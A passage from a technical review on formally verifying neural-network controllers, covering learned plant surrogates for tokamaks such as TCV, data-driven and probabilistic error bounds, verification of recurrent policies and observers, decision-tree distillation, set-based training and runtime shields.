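A neural network that predicts the next state consists of weights and activation functions, so a verification tool can propagate bounds through it as it does through the policy. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* trains such models with a penalty that keeps their reachable sets small. These models predicted almost as well as ordinary ones and were much easier to bound.

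The same tool was tested on a simulated group of six linked drones with 72 states, six times as many as the ARCH drone has, but the test had no specification to prove. The tool computed reachable sets for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position dimensions, these sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the ranges covered by 100,000 simulated runs. For a single drone with a neural controller, making the horizon five times as long raised the median ratio of computed to sampled volume from 1.9 to 18.6, and 42% of the runs produced infinite sets. Splitting the range of starting angles lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

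All these guarantees apply to the model. For learned models, the paper suggests adding error bounds from a method such as conformal prediction. Its hardware test, in which a robot arm pushed a T-shaped object, was only qualitative and provided no such bound.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, built a surrogate of a real tokamak, TCV, by combining physics equations with neural networks. It predicts what happens when operators reduce the plasma current to end a discharge. The team trained it on records of 311 discharges and tested it on another 131. For most quantities, 95% of the errors were within tens of percent.

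This accuracy was enough to plan better shutdowns. On the last day of experiments, all four discharges ended below the target current, including two that started from a plasma current 20% higher than in any comparable record. The same accuracy is not enough for a proof, because the figure covers only 95% of errors and sets no limit on the rest. Allowing for errors of tens of percent would also use up the margin in many specifications.

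An earlier discharge ended in a disruption because the plasma's vertical instability was very sensitive to its distance from the inner wall, which the control system didn't hold exactly. The training hadn't included errors in this distance, so the team added random ones. They also warn that a tokamak's behaviour drifts, for example with the condition of its walls, so an error bound from old discharges may not hold for new ones.

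Training a policy on a surrogate can make the surrogate's errors worse, because reinforcement learning favors actions that earn a high reward, including those that earn it only because the surrogate is wrong. In the EXL-50U study, Shi and colleagues measured this effect by treating FGE as the true plant. They trained four surrogates on FGE data, trained a policy on each, and ran the policies in FGE for up to 400 steps under six conditions.

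| Data for the surrogate | Prediction error | Conditions completed | Average share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Varied plasma properties | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Varied current targets | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both varied | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The policy trained on the most accurate surrogate failed after about 173 steps in its worst condition. The policy from the surrogate trained on varied plasma properties lasted about 377 steps in its worst condition, although that surrogate's prediction error was nearly twice as large. With one policy per surrogate, the ranking could be chance, but it shows that a low average prediction error doesn't guarantee good control. Policies trained with random noise in their actions completed 5 of 24 runs, against 19 for the others. Shi and colleagues also show a real EXL-50U discharge that drifted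 after a learned controller took over, although control on the surrogate had stayed within tolerance.

The surrogates would also be hard to verify. Each is a three-layer transformer that reads 30 past steps, with 19 plasma and coil values and 12 voltages per step. A verification tool would have to carry about 900 numbers from one step to the next. Transformers were hard for even the best tool in VNN-COMP, where each problem involved only a single pass through the network.

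### Widening a model until it covers the data

Conformance testing gives the model room for error. Engineers add a disturbance w to each step,

x(k+1) = g(x(k), u(k)) + w(k),

and widen the permitted range of w until the model can reproduce every recorded run. If the largest recorded difference between prediction and measurement is 0.01, w may take any value from −0.01 to 0.01. A tool then proves the specification for all such disturbances.

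The result covers every recorded step and many combinations of errors that never occurred together. But one new step with an error of 0.011 would invalidate the model. The records also come from the controller that was running at the time, and a new policy may take the plant to states where the errors are larger. On TCV, the recordings contain sensor readings but not full states, so engineers could test only whether the model reproduces those readings.

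*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) describes a related approach that keeps every model consistent with the data. Suppose the plant is x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), with a unknown and w between −0.01 and 0.01. If x goes from 0.5 to 0.26, a must lie between 0.50 and 0.54. If x later goes from 1 to 0.515, a must lie between 0.505 and 0.525. The method computes the reachable set for all remaining values of a, and new measurements can only narrow that range.

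This gives a proof for the unknown plant, provided the plant has the assumed form and the disturbance stays within its limit. If w can actually reach 0.03, the second measurement allows any a between 0.485 and 0.545, so the narrower range might exclude the true value.

### Proofs from data under stronger assumptions

Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to stability certificates. They assume the plant has the form x' = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as x₁x₃ or u, and A contains unknown coefficients that are inferred from data. When the measurements contain bounded noise, many values of A fit the data. Their condition requires the Lyapunov function to decrease for every such value, so the true plant is stable whichever value is correct.

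The basic method, with noise-free data, was tested on the magnet and on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Each system has three states, and its policy and Lyapunov function have 80 hidden neurons each. For the magnet, 50 measurements were enough to identify the plant. The method's list of functions may contain unnecessary ones, but it must include every function that the plant needs. A plasma whose boundary comes from a numerical solver has no obvious list of this kind.

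Without such a list, many methods assume a **Lipschitz constant** L, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) uses known constants to draw a region around each recorded next state. If the plant starts at a distance d from the recorded state, with the same command and disturbance, its next state is at most L·d from the recorded next state. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) also assumes a Lipschitz condition, as well as bounded noise.

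Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because measurements at two points don't limit what happens between them. Suppose a model's error is at most 0.01 at points spaced 0.1 apart along a line. If the error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, it can't exceed 0.02 between the points, since every location is within 0.05 of a measurement. With a constant of 10, the limit rises to 0.51.

Two nearby points with very different outputs are enough to refute a proposed Lipschitz constant, but data can't confirm one. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) estimates the constant from samples and acknowledges that theory doesn't ensure the over-approximation while the data are sparse. The number of measurements needed for dense data grows exponentially, as it does with splitting, because they have to cover every combination of states and commands.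 In a tokamak, the constant might also be very large near states where the plasma boundary changes abruptly.

### Probabilistic bounds on the model's error

Statistical methods don't need these constants, but their guarantees are only probabilistic. Engineers can run the machine many times, record the model's error, and use conformal prediction to choose an ε that the error won't exceed in most new runs. Doing this separately for each step works badly over long horizons. If the bound fails with a probability of 0.1% per step, adding these probabilities over 10,000 steps gives an upper bound of 10 on the chance of any failure, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

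*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives each complete trajectory a single score instead, so the number of calibration runs doesn't depend on the horizon. The method also doesn't need a noise bound or a Lipschitz constant. The tests covered a five-state linear system and a two-state nonlinear one.

In the simplest version, engineers take the largest error in M runs as the bound. With confidence 1 − β, the chance that a new run exceeds it is at most 1 − β^(1/M), the same formula as for failure-free trials. With β = 0.001, a 1% limit requires 688 runs. The 131 test discharges for the TCV shutdown model would give a limit of about 5% if they were independent runs of one policy under unchanging conditions, but they weren't.

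Simulated runs are far easier to produce than real discharges. The TCV shutdown model can simulate about 10,000 shutdowns per second, so an hour of simulation without a failure would put an upper bound of about one in five million on the failure probability. But that bound would apply to failures in the model, and how far to trust it for the real plant would still depend on the real discharges.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Suppose the surrogate's error stays below ε in at least 95% of runs, and a tool proves that the surrogate meets the specification even with errors of up to ε added at every step. The real machine then meets the specification in at least 95% of runs, at the same confidence level. The formal proof doesn't raise that percentage. The runs used to calibrate ε should come from the policy being verified, because a different policy may visit states where the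 surrogate is less accurate. A team would therefore have to run the policy on the machine hundreds of times before it had the guarantee.

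## Can controllers with memory or partial measurements be verified?

Controllers with memory or partial measurements can be verified, but so far only in small examples. The policies in the ARCH competition are all feedforward networks, and most of them read the plant's full state at every step. Real sensors usually measure only part of the state, and commands often take effect late. A policy can compensate by storing past readings and commands, but a proof then has to track the stored values too. The competition's closest example is its collision-avoidance problem, where the last advisory determines which of nine networks chooses the next advisory.

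### Why a policy may need a history

Suppose the policy for the cart and pole reads the cart's position and the pole's angle, but neither velocity. A pole that leans two degrees to the right gives the same readings whether it is falling or swinging back up. Two angle readings taken 0.02 seconds apart show which way the pole is moving, but dividing by such a short time magnifies sensor errors. If each reading can be off by 0.001 radians, the calculated rate can be off by 0.1 radians per second. Comparing readings further apart reduces this error but makes the rate less up to date.

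Delays cause a different problem. In the one-state plant from the two-neuron example, let each command act one step late:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k−1).

The policy u = −1.2x would bring x to zero in one step if there were no delay, but with the delay x oscillates and grows by about 10% per step on average. A policy that stores its last command can predict the next state, 1.2x(k) + u(k−1). If it sets u(k) to −1.2 times that value, x reaches zero in two steps.

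Memory can also remove a persistent error. If a disturbance adds 0.1 to the undelayed plant at every step, x settles at 0.2 under the policy u = −0.7x, because the same reading always produces the same command. Subtracting a tenth of the sum of past errors from the command brings x back to zero.

Some tasks depend on history even when the sensors are perfect. A robot that must visit two rooms in order has to record whether it has already visited the first. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Liu and colleagues used a recurrent network for such tasks and ran the policy on a real mobile robot.

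### Evidence from TCV

The learned controller on TCV has no memory, but the critic that helped train it does. The critic contains an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. Degrave and colleagues compared it with feedforward critics of several sizes, and kept the policy feedforward throughout:

| Critic | Weights and biases | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
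| Recurrent | 718,337 | best |
| Feedforward, similar in size to the policy | 266,497 | notably worse |
| Feedforward, 512 units wide | 926,209 | still worse |
| Feedforward, 1,024 units wide | 3,425,281 | still worse |

The largest feedforward critic has nearly five times as many parameters as the recurrent one, so size doesn't explain its weaker result. A single set of readings seems to leave out information that matters for predicting future reward. For example, the simulated readings and commands were delayed, and neither network received the plasma's resistance or pressure during training.

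This is only indirect evidence that the policy itself needs memory, because the feedforward policy went on to control real plasmas accurately. However, it left steady errors in some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation. Degrave and colleagues suggest that a recurrent policy could remove these errors, but warn that it might adapt too closely to the simulator and perform worse on TCV. A proof based on the same simulator would not reveal that problem.

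### What memory adds to a proof

A simple recurrent policy updates a list of numbers h, called its hidden state, and computes its command from them:

h(k) = max(0, W·h(k−1) + M·y(k) + b)

u(k) = C·h(k) + d.

Here y contains the current measurements, and W, M, C, b and d are trained weights and biases. The plant state x no longer determines what the closed loop will do next, because the same x can occur with different values of h. The proof therefore has to treat x and h together as one larger state.

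Take a plant with 12 states, all of them measured. A policy that reads the last ten sets of measurements has 120 inputs. Nine of those sets come from earlier steps, so they add 108 states to the plant's 12. A recurrent layer of 64 units adds 64 states instead, for a total of 76. Halving the range of every state would give

- 4,096 boxes without memory,
- about 8 × 10²² boxes with the recurrent layer,
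- about 10³⁶ boxes with the stack of measurements.

These counts overstate the difficulty for reachability analysis. If the memory is empty at the start, everything stored in it later follows from the 12 starting values, so a tool only has to split the ranges of those values. Moving old measurements along the stack also adds no approximation error. But the tool must keep track of how the memory and the plant state depend on each other. In the delay example, separate intervals for x and the stored command grow by a factor of 2.4 per step, even though the true state goes to zero.

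Memory is a bigger problem for stability certificates, which must hold for every combination of plant state and memory in a region. With the recurrent layer, that region would have 76 dimensions, whereas the largest complete Lyapunov proof among the results so far covers eight.

Verification also has to account for what the memory contains at the start. If a policy on TCV recorded measurements before the handover, the initial set would have to include every history the conventional controller could produce. Resetting the memory at the handover avoids this, but the policy then has to act before it has collected any history.

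### Recurrent networks

One way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it over time, as tools can do with a feedforward policy in a closed loop, but with direct connections between successive copies of the network. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a 2019 paper by Akintunde and colleagues for this approach and note that it scales poorly with the number of steps.

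Zhang and Xu describe two alternatives to unrolling. A 2020 method by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz replaces the recurrent network with a smaller feedforward one that over-approximates it. This scales better, but accumulated error can leave the result inconclusive. Other teams propagate star sets through the recurrent network step by step. A star set resembles a zonotope, but linear constraints on its factors allow less symmetrical shapes. Zhang and Xu class all of these as methods for isolated networks, although the 2019 paper's title refers to "agent-environment systems", in which the network acts on its surroundings.

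Research on recurrent networks inside a control loop has mostly addressed stability. In 2025, for example, La Bella and colleagues published conditions that guarantee stability within a region around the equilibrium. Researchers usually write such conditions as linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation software can solve. But proving that a machine converges to the equilibrium doesn't prove that it avoids obstacles on the way.

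Zhang and Xu's method computes reachable sets for a closed loop in which both the policy and the plant model are recurrent ReLU networks. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with factors that can only be −1 or 1 and linear constraints that connect the factors. Each neuron whose input can have either sign gets one of these two-valued factors, so a single set can represent both cases exactly. The method also pairs each later state with its starting state, so it can work backward from an unsafe region as well as forward.

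The number of two-valued factors grows with the horizon, so users can limit how many neurons the method treats exactly. The method encloses the graph of each remaining neuron in a triangle. If a neuron's input ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the triangle's area is −ℓu/2, and the method exactly treats the neurons that would have the largest triangles. For example, a neuron with an input range from −1 to 1 has a triangle of area 0.5, so it takes priority over one with a range from −0.1 to 1.9, whose triangle has an area of 0.095.

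The main test uses two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four states and two commands. The policy has eight recurrent units and the plant model has four. Zhang and Xu compute the reachable sets at the start and after each of four 0.1-second control steps. By the last step, nine neurons could have either sign. A 64-unit policy over 50 steps could need as many as 3,200 binary factors for the policy alone.

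The test demonstrates the calculation but does not prove safety. Zhang and Xu chose an unsafe region that the loop can enter, then computed the starting states that lead there. The results also apply to the plant network rather than the carts, and the paper does not bound the difference between them. That difference could be large because, as the paper defines the model, the plant network starts with an empty memory and receives only the policy's command, so information about where the carts start can reach it only through that command.

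### A learned observer

Engineers often separate memory from control by using an observer, a program that estimates the full state from past measurements. The policy then works from the estimate. Yang and colleagues train an observer, a policy and a Lyapunov function together. With plant equations f, sensor equations h and a correction network φ, their observer updates its estimate z by the rule

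z(k+1) = f(z(k), u(k)) + φ(z(k), y(k) − h(z(k))) − φ(z(k), 0).

The first term predicts the next state from the current estimate. The other two correct the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected measurements. If the estimate is exactly right, this difference is zero, so the two correction terms cancel and the estimate stays right.

An observer of this kind is a recurrent network whose hidden state z estimates the plant's state x. This helps with the proof because Yang and colleagues can replace z with the estimation error e = z − x, which should shrink to zero. The Lyapunov function then has to show that x reaches its target and e vanishes. The drawback is that every plant state appears twice in the proof, once as itself and once as an error.

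For a pendulum whose controller sees only the angle, the proof therefore has to cover four state variables instead of two. Verification took 94 seconds, compared with 33 for a pendulum whose controller sees both angle and speed. The comparison is rough because the angle-only pendulum also had a much weaker motor, which could supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

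The drone in the 8.9-hour proof measures distances of up to 5 metres along six lidar beams. These distances depend on its height and tilt but not on its velocities, so the controller must infer the velocities over time. Shi and colleagues later used the same formulation for their faster proof. Yang and colleagues found that training could easily diverge unless they also rewarded the observer directly for accurate predictions.

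Both of Yang and colleagues' proofs assume uncertainty only in the starting state and the starting estimate. They also assume that the sensors have no noise and that the observer uses the same equations as the plant. On TCV, an observer of this form would have to evaluate a plasma model within the 50 microseconds available to the policy. The full simulator would probably be much too slow, so engineers would need a simplified model and a bound on its error.

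### Bounding the error instead of tracking the memory

The proof can also leave out the observer. Lin and colleagues assume only that the estimate differs from the true state by no more than a stated amount. Their Hamilton-Jacobi method treats this error as a worst-case disturbance, as it can with model error. The estimator could be a recurrent network of any size, because the calculation doesn't include its memory. But allowing for the worst possible errors can again make the result pessimistic.

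In one test, an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of a runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns the estimates into steering commands. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images and set error bounds to cover a chosen share of them. The starting state was safe when the bounds covered 99.68% of the errors, but not when they covered 99.7%.

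Even 99.68% coverage leaves out about one error in 300. If the aircraft processed ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. Such an error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

The other main test involves a three-state rover that must avoid obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. The verifier α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound the policy's commands, and the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation took another 20 seconds for a horizon of five seconds. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid point with random errors, using the conventional controller that the neural policy imitates. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting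 states that the calculation found.

In a simpler version with one obstacle, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, which propagates sets, on a policy with two layers of 128 neurons (about 17,200 weights and biases). The volume of starting states that NNV 2.0 marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 times as large as the new method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

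However, the Hamilton-Jacobi method needs a grid over the whole state space. At 100 points per dimension, the grid would have a million points for three state variables and 10¹⁶ for eight. The solution on the grid is also a numerical approximation, so a fully rigorous proof would need a bound on the error between grid points.

### What the software supports

The code for all three closed-loop approaches is public. In the next table, "states in the proof" includes any memory or estimation error that the calculation tracks.

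| Tested system | Plant states | States in the proof | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two carts, recurrent policy | 4 | 4, plus 12 hidden units | 4 steps | reachable sets only |
| Pendulum, angle measured | 2 | 4 | unlimited | stability proved |
| Planar drone with lidar | 4 | 8 | unlimited | stability proved |
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 3 | 20 s | safe for bounded errors |
| Rover | 3 | 3 | 5 s | safe starting states found |

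These programs have not been shown to work for all the uses proposed in the papers. Zhang and Xu expect their method to extend to nonlinear plant equations and other types of network, but they tested it only with recurrent ReLU networks for both plant and policy. Lin and colleagues leave more realistic sensor models to future work. Manganaris and colleagues report that NNV 2.0 accepts recurrent networks, but that doesn't mean it can verify them in a closed loop.

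Controllers with partial measurements but no memory are easier for verification tools to support. If a policy reads lidar distances directly, the tool only has to place the sensor equations between the plant and the network, which adds no states. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Sun and colleagues that did this for a simulated planar drone with linear dynamics and a ReLU policy.

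None of these works verifies an LSTM or transformer policy in a closed loop. An LSTM is harder to bound than a simple recurrent layer because it multiplies its stored values by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input. If a gate can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and the stored value between −1 and 1, standard linear bounds on their product can be off by 0.1 in every unit at every step. Each unit also carries two numbers from each step to the next, so a policy with a 256-unit LSTM like the one in TCV's critic would add 512 states to the proof.

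Transformers usually need a stack of past inputs, and they multiply variables together. Manganaris and colleagues describe transformer and diffusion policies as "often opaque to current analyzers" and list verifying them as future work.

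## Can a learned policy be made verifiable by distilling, retraining or guarding it?

When a policy is too complex to verify, engineers can instead verify a simpler policy trained to imitate it (distillation). They can also retrain the original so that tools can bound its commands more tightly, or leave it unverified and put a small verified program between it and the machine.

### Decision trees as students

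A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, such as whether the pole leans more than two degrees to the right. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which contains a command. Every leaf covers a box of inputs, so a verification tool can check the tree one box at a time.

The one-state plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) shows why this helps. A tree can divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 leaves of width 0.1, each of which outputs −1.2 times its midpoint m. The next state is 1.2(x − m), which is never more than 0.06 from zero. Interval arithmetic finds this range exactly because the command is constant within a leaf. One pass over the 20 leaves proves that x stays between −1 and 1 forever. However, the state may never settle at zero, and the command jumps whenever x crosses from one leaf to the next. A grid this fine over the 12 states of the ARCH drone would need about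 4 × 10¹⁵ leaves, so a practical tree has to place its tests where they matter most.

If a student is trained only on recordings of the teacher's commands, a small error can carry it into states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, corrects this by running the student, labeling the states it visits with the commands the teacher would have given, adding these examples to the data and training again.

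Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weight for how much each decision matters. Their method, VIPER, favours examples according to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward if the teacher acts from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if some other action a comes first. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. It is large when one wrong move would drop the pole and small when any mistake is easy to correct. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a student that differs from its teacher in a single state earns nothing, while another that differs almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward.

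The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, while DAgger needed one of 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward: tree, neural network | Proof about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
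| Atari Pong | 769 | 21, 21 | how far five sampled states can shift before the command changes |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250, 250 | never misses the ball (after a repair) |
| Cart and pole, moving right | 3 | 200, 200 | pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014, 4,189 | none |

The policies earn high rewards, but the proofs about them are limited. The cart-and-pole proof covers ten control steps of a linear approximation, whereas the ARCH version of the problem has 500 steps and nonlinear equations. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a tree would bring the cart and pole to rest, they found that neither the tree nor its neural teacher was stable. They switched to a teacher from conventional control theory and put linear formulas in the tree's leaves instead of constants. The resulting proof covered only starting states with every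 variable within 0.03 of zero, and it used a polynomial approximation of the system.

### A proof about the student

In the simplified Pong game, the solver Z3 found a flaw in the 31-node tree. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues made two separate fixes, adding a node to the tree and lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

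The original neural network did not have this flaw, though it may have had others. A proof or counterexample for the student therefore establishes nothing about the original network, so engineers who want the guarantee have to run the student on the machine.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) automates repairs of this kind. When a multi-step reachability calculation fails, its method derives constraints for repairing the controller. The method applies to controllers that, like trees, divide their inputs into a finite number of regions, so it does not need to bound neurons over continuous ranges. It still draws a box around each computed set, so the wrapping effect remains.

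High average agreement between student and teacher cannot replace a proof. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains one tree per agent on 100,000 examples with 50 input features each. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. The paper measures fidelity as the share of 20,000 further examples on which tree and network choose the same action. Even at 99% fidelity, the two would differ on about 100 decisions in a run of 10,000 steps, and all of these could fall at critical moments.

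A student can also be a short program or formula. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distils a policy for mobile-phone networks into symbolic rules. A single rule for all the commands would have too many candidates to search, so the method finds a separate rule for each command. A module then enforces the constraints that link the commands. On TCV, the same approach would replace one search for a rule that sets all 19 coil voltages with 19 smaller searches, one per coil. But all the coils act on the same plasma, so a proof would still have to consider the 19 rules together.

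### Linking the student to the teacher

Engineers can keep the original policy in service if they prove a bound on its distance from the student. This is the idea behind guaranteed model reduction. Let N be the teacher and S a smaller student, and suppose a tool proves that

|N(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a region D.

A second calculation then verifies the closed loop with the student, allowing for an error of up to ε in every command, just as it would allow for the error in an approximate plant model. The proof also covers the teacher, provided the computed sets never leave D. In the one-state plant, if the student is u = −0.7x and the teacher stays within 0.05 of it, the state ends up within 0.1 of zero under either policy.

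The large network appears only in an open-loop comparison, without a plant or a sequence of control steps, and the calculation over the full horizon contains only the small network. The comparison can still take a lot of computation, because the dependency problem affects it too. If two identical networks both produce commands between −0.7 and 0.7, bounding their outputs separately allows a difference of up to 1.4, even though the outputs are equal for any given input. To get a tighter bound, the tool has to track how both outputs depend on the input, often over many small regions.

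*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) reports a proof that took 89 hours and 13 minutes. It showed that a student network stays within ε = 0.6 of a larger teacher, which has five layers of 1,024 neurons and approximates the three-state Lorenz system. The teacher is a plant model rather than a policy, but the comparison has the same form. The TCV policy has a fifth as many neurons but takes 92 measurements as inputs, so comparing it with a student could be much harder.

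### Training for smaller output sets

Retraining keeps the neural network but changes what it learns. One approach is to train the policy together with a Lyapunov function, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes several ways to do this. Other methods make the policy less sensitive to small changes in its inputs and need no certificate.

Adversarial training finds a small input error that makes the policy perform badly and trains the policy on it. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses whole sets of inputs instead. At each training state, the method forms a box containing every input that the permitted errors could produce and propagates it through the policy as a zonotope. The resulting set encloses all the commands the policy could give for those inputs. Training moves the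 centre of this set towards a higher reward, as usual, and shrinks the set by penalising the logarithm of its width.

To compare the methods, Wendl and colleagues computed a guaranteed minimum reward for each policy under the worst permitted errors. Set-based policies remained verifiable for errors up to nine times as large as those the other methods could tolerate. Adversarially trained policies resisted the type of attack used in their training, but their guaranteed rewards were no higher than those of ordinarily trained policies.

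The simpler set-based version, which shrinks only the set of commands, took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as an ordinary policy. A version that also propagates sets through the critic took 4.2 to 5.3 times as long. The simpler version's training time might be acceptable to tokamak teams that already train a new policy for each experiment. But the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the network. By the paper's complexity formula, a policy with the TCV network's layer sizes would need a few hundred times as much computation per training example as the small policies in these tests.

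The policies can also become too cautious. A simulated drone that moves only up and down reached its target height more slowly after set-based training. There is also a limit to how insensitive a policy can become, because it must respond to the state enough to stabilize an unstable plant. In the one-state plant, the policy u = −gx is stable only if g is between 0.2 and 2.2. If the verifier bounds the state and command with separate intervals, they grow by a factor of 1.2 + g per step. Reducing g from 0.7 towards 0.2 lowers that factor from 1.9 towards 1.4, so the intervals still grow. Retraining makes verification easier here, but the verifier still has to track how the command depends on the state.

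### Two networks for the same robot

The ARCH competition's navigation problem includes two policies of the same size for the same robot to test how much training matters. Sasaki and colleagues report how finely some tools had to split the initial set for each policy.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
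| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the set-trained network, and CROWN-Reach was about six times as fast. Here, how smoothly the policy responds to its inputs mattered far more than its neuron count.

This is only one pair of networks, but in their own tests Wendl and colleagues obtained nearly the same times with CORA and CROWN-Reach. They also ran the tool NNV, which verified the set-trained policy in 32 minutes but could not verify the ordinary one. They report layer sizes of 64 and 32 neurons, so their policies may not be the ones in the competition.

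The benefit for larger plants is less certain. Wendl and colleagues also trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose dynamics current closed-loop tools don't support. The set-trained policies held up well against simulated attacks but had no proof, because retraining a policy doesn't supply a plant model that a tool can use.

### Guarding an unverified policy

A runtime shield checks each command before it reaches the machine. It relies on a safe set of states, chosen so that from each one, at least one available command keeps the next state in the set. If the policy's command would do so, the shield lets it through. Otherwise the shield substitutes a command from a backup controller, so a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

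The policy doesn't appear in this proof, so it could be a transformer of any size. The hard part is now the safe set. Suppose the one-state plant accepts only commands between −0.2 and 0.2. The largest safe set then runs from −1 to 1, because beyond those points even a full command can't stop x from growing. At x = 0.9, the next state without control would be 1.08, so the shield lets through only commands of −0.08 or below.

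Model error shrinks the safe set. A prediction error of up to 0.05 per step narrows the set to between −0.75 and 0.75, and an error of up to 0.2 leaves only x = 0. The shield also needs the state as an input. On a tokamak, the state has to be estimated from magnetic measurements, and the shield has to allow for the error in that estimate.

Many shields use a barrier function and solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the policy's choice. Nath and colleagues note that barrier functions are hard to find for nonlinear robots, and that many methods assume much simpler dynamics. The optimisation also makes the closed loop hard to analyse. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) therefore trains a network to imitate such a controller and computes a box of reachable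 states for the system under the network's control. It then widens the box by a bound on how far the two systems' trajectories can separate, so that the box also contains the states reachable under the original controller. This links the student to its teacher through a bound on their trajectories instead of their commands.

Nath and colleagues avoid barrier functions by verifying paths in advance. They build a library of paths from a large generative planner, keeping only those that their small tracking policy can provably follow safely. During operation, the system imitates the planner's choices when they are safe and otherwise follows a nearby verified path. Their wheeled test robot can usually stop if something goes wrong, but an unstable plasma has no such resting state.

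Xu and colleagues also prepare safe sets in advance, along a planned path. For every state in one set, some command leads to the next set despite bounded disturbances. An optimisation program could find that command at each step, but they warn that it may be too slow for real-time use. They instead train a network to steer through the sets, so their guarantee for the network is only statistical. Their example is a simple car.

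### Guarding at 10 kHz

On TCV, the shield and the policy would have to share the 50 microseconds available in each control cycle. In the ARCH competition, the fastest complete proof for a plant with continuous motion took 0.04 seconds, or 400 TCV cycles, so a shield couldn't run such a proof before each command. Engineers would have to compute the safe set beforehand so that the shield only had to run a quick test.

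A quick test seems possible with a linear plant model. A model with 386 states, the same number as the one for EXL-50U, and 19 commands needs about 156,000 multiplications to predict the next state. The TCV policy itself needs about 260,000. If linear inequalities define the safe set, checking each one adds a few hundred more. A smaller model would need less computation but be less accurate, and the safe set would have to shrink to allow for the extra error. Solving an optimisation problem could take several times as much computation.

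A slower shield could run alongside the policy and step in only after detecting a problem, but an unstable plasma leaves little time for this. At TCV's highest measured growth rate, a vertical displacement doubles in about 0.5 milliseconds, or five control steps. Suppose the policy fails and pushes the plasma the wrong way at full voltage until the shield takes over. In a one-state model with this growth rate, a two-step delay halves the range of displacements from which the backup can recover, and a five-step delay reduces it to zero.

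The backup also depends on the same equipment as the policy, so a stuck TCV power supply won't respond properly to the shield's commands either. A shield that intervenes wrongly can also do damage, as happened on TCV when the protection system misclassified a planned shutdown as a disruption and caused an actual disruption.

Guarding should be easier when the learned policy only sets targets, such as heating power or coil currents, and a conventional controller handles the fast instability. The shield then has more time for each decision, and it rejects targets that the fast controller can't follow safely. Engineers would still need to prove which targets are safe, but the proof would concern a controller they designed themselves, with no large neural network in the loop.

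## How fast is the gap closing?

In the ARCH competition, the largest verified control loops have not grown since 2023 in neurons, states or control steps, though the tools have become faster on the same problems, in some cases more than tenfold. The gap has stayed roughly constant for fast controllers on real machines, which are still about the same size, but has widened for general-purpose robot policies, which have become much larger.

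### What the competition results show

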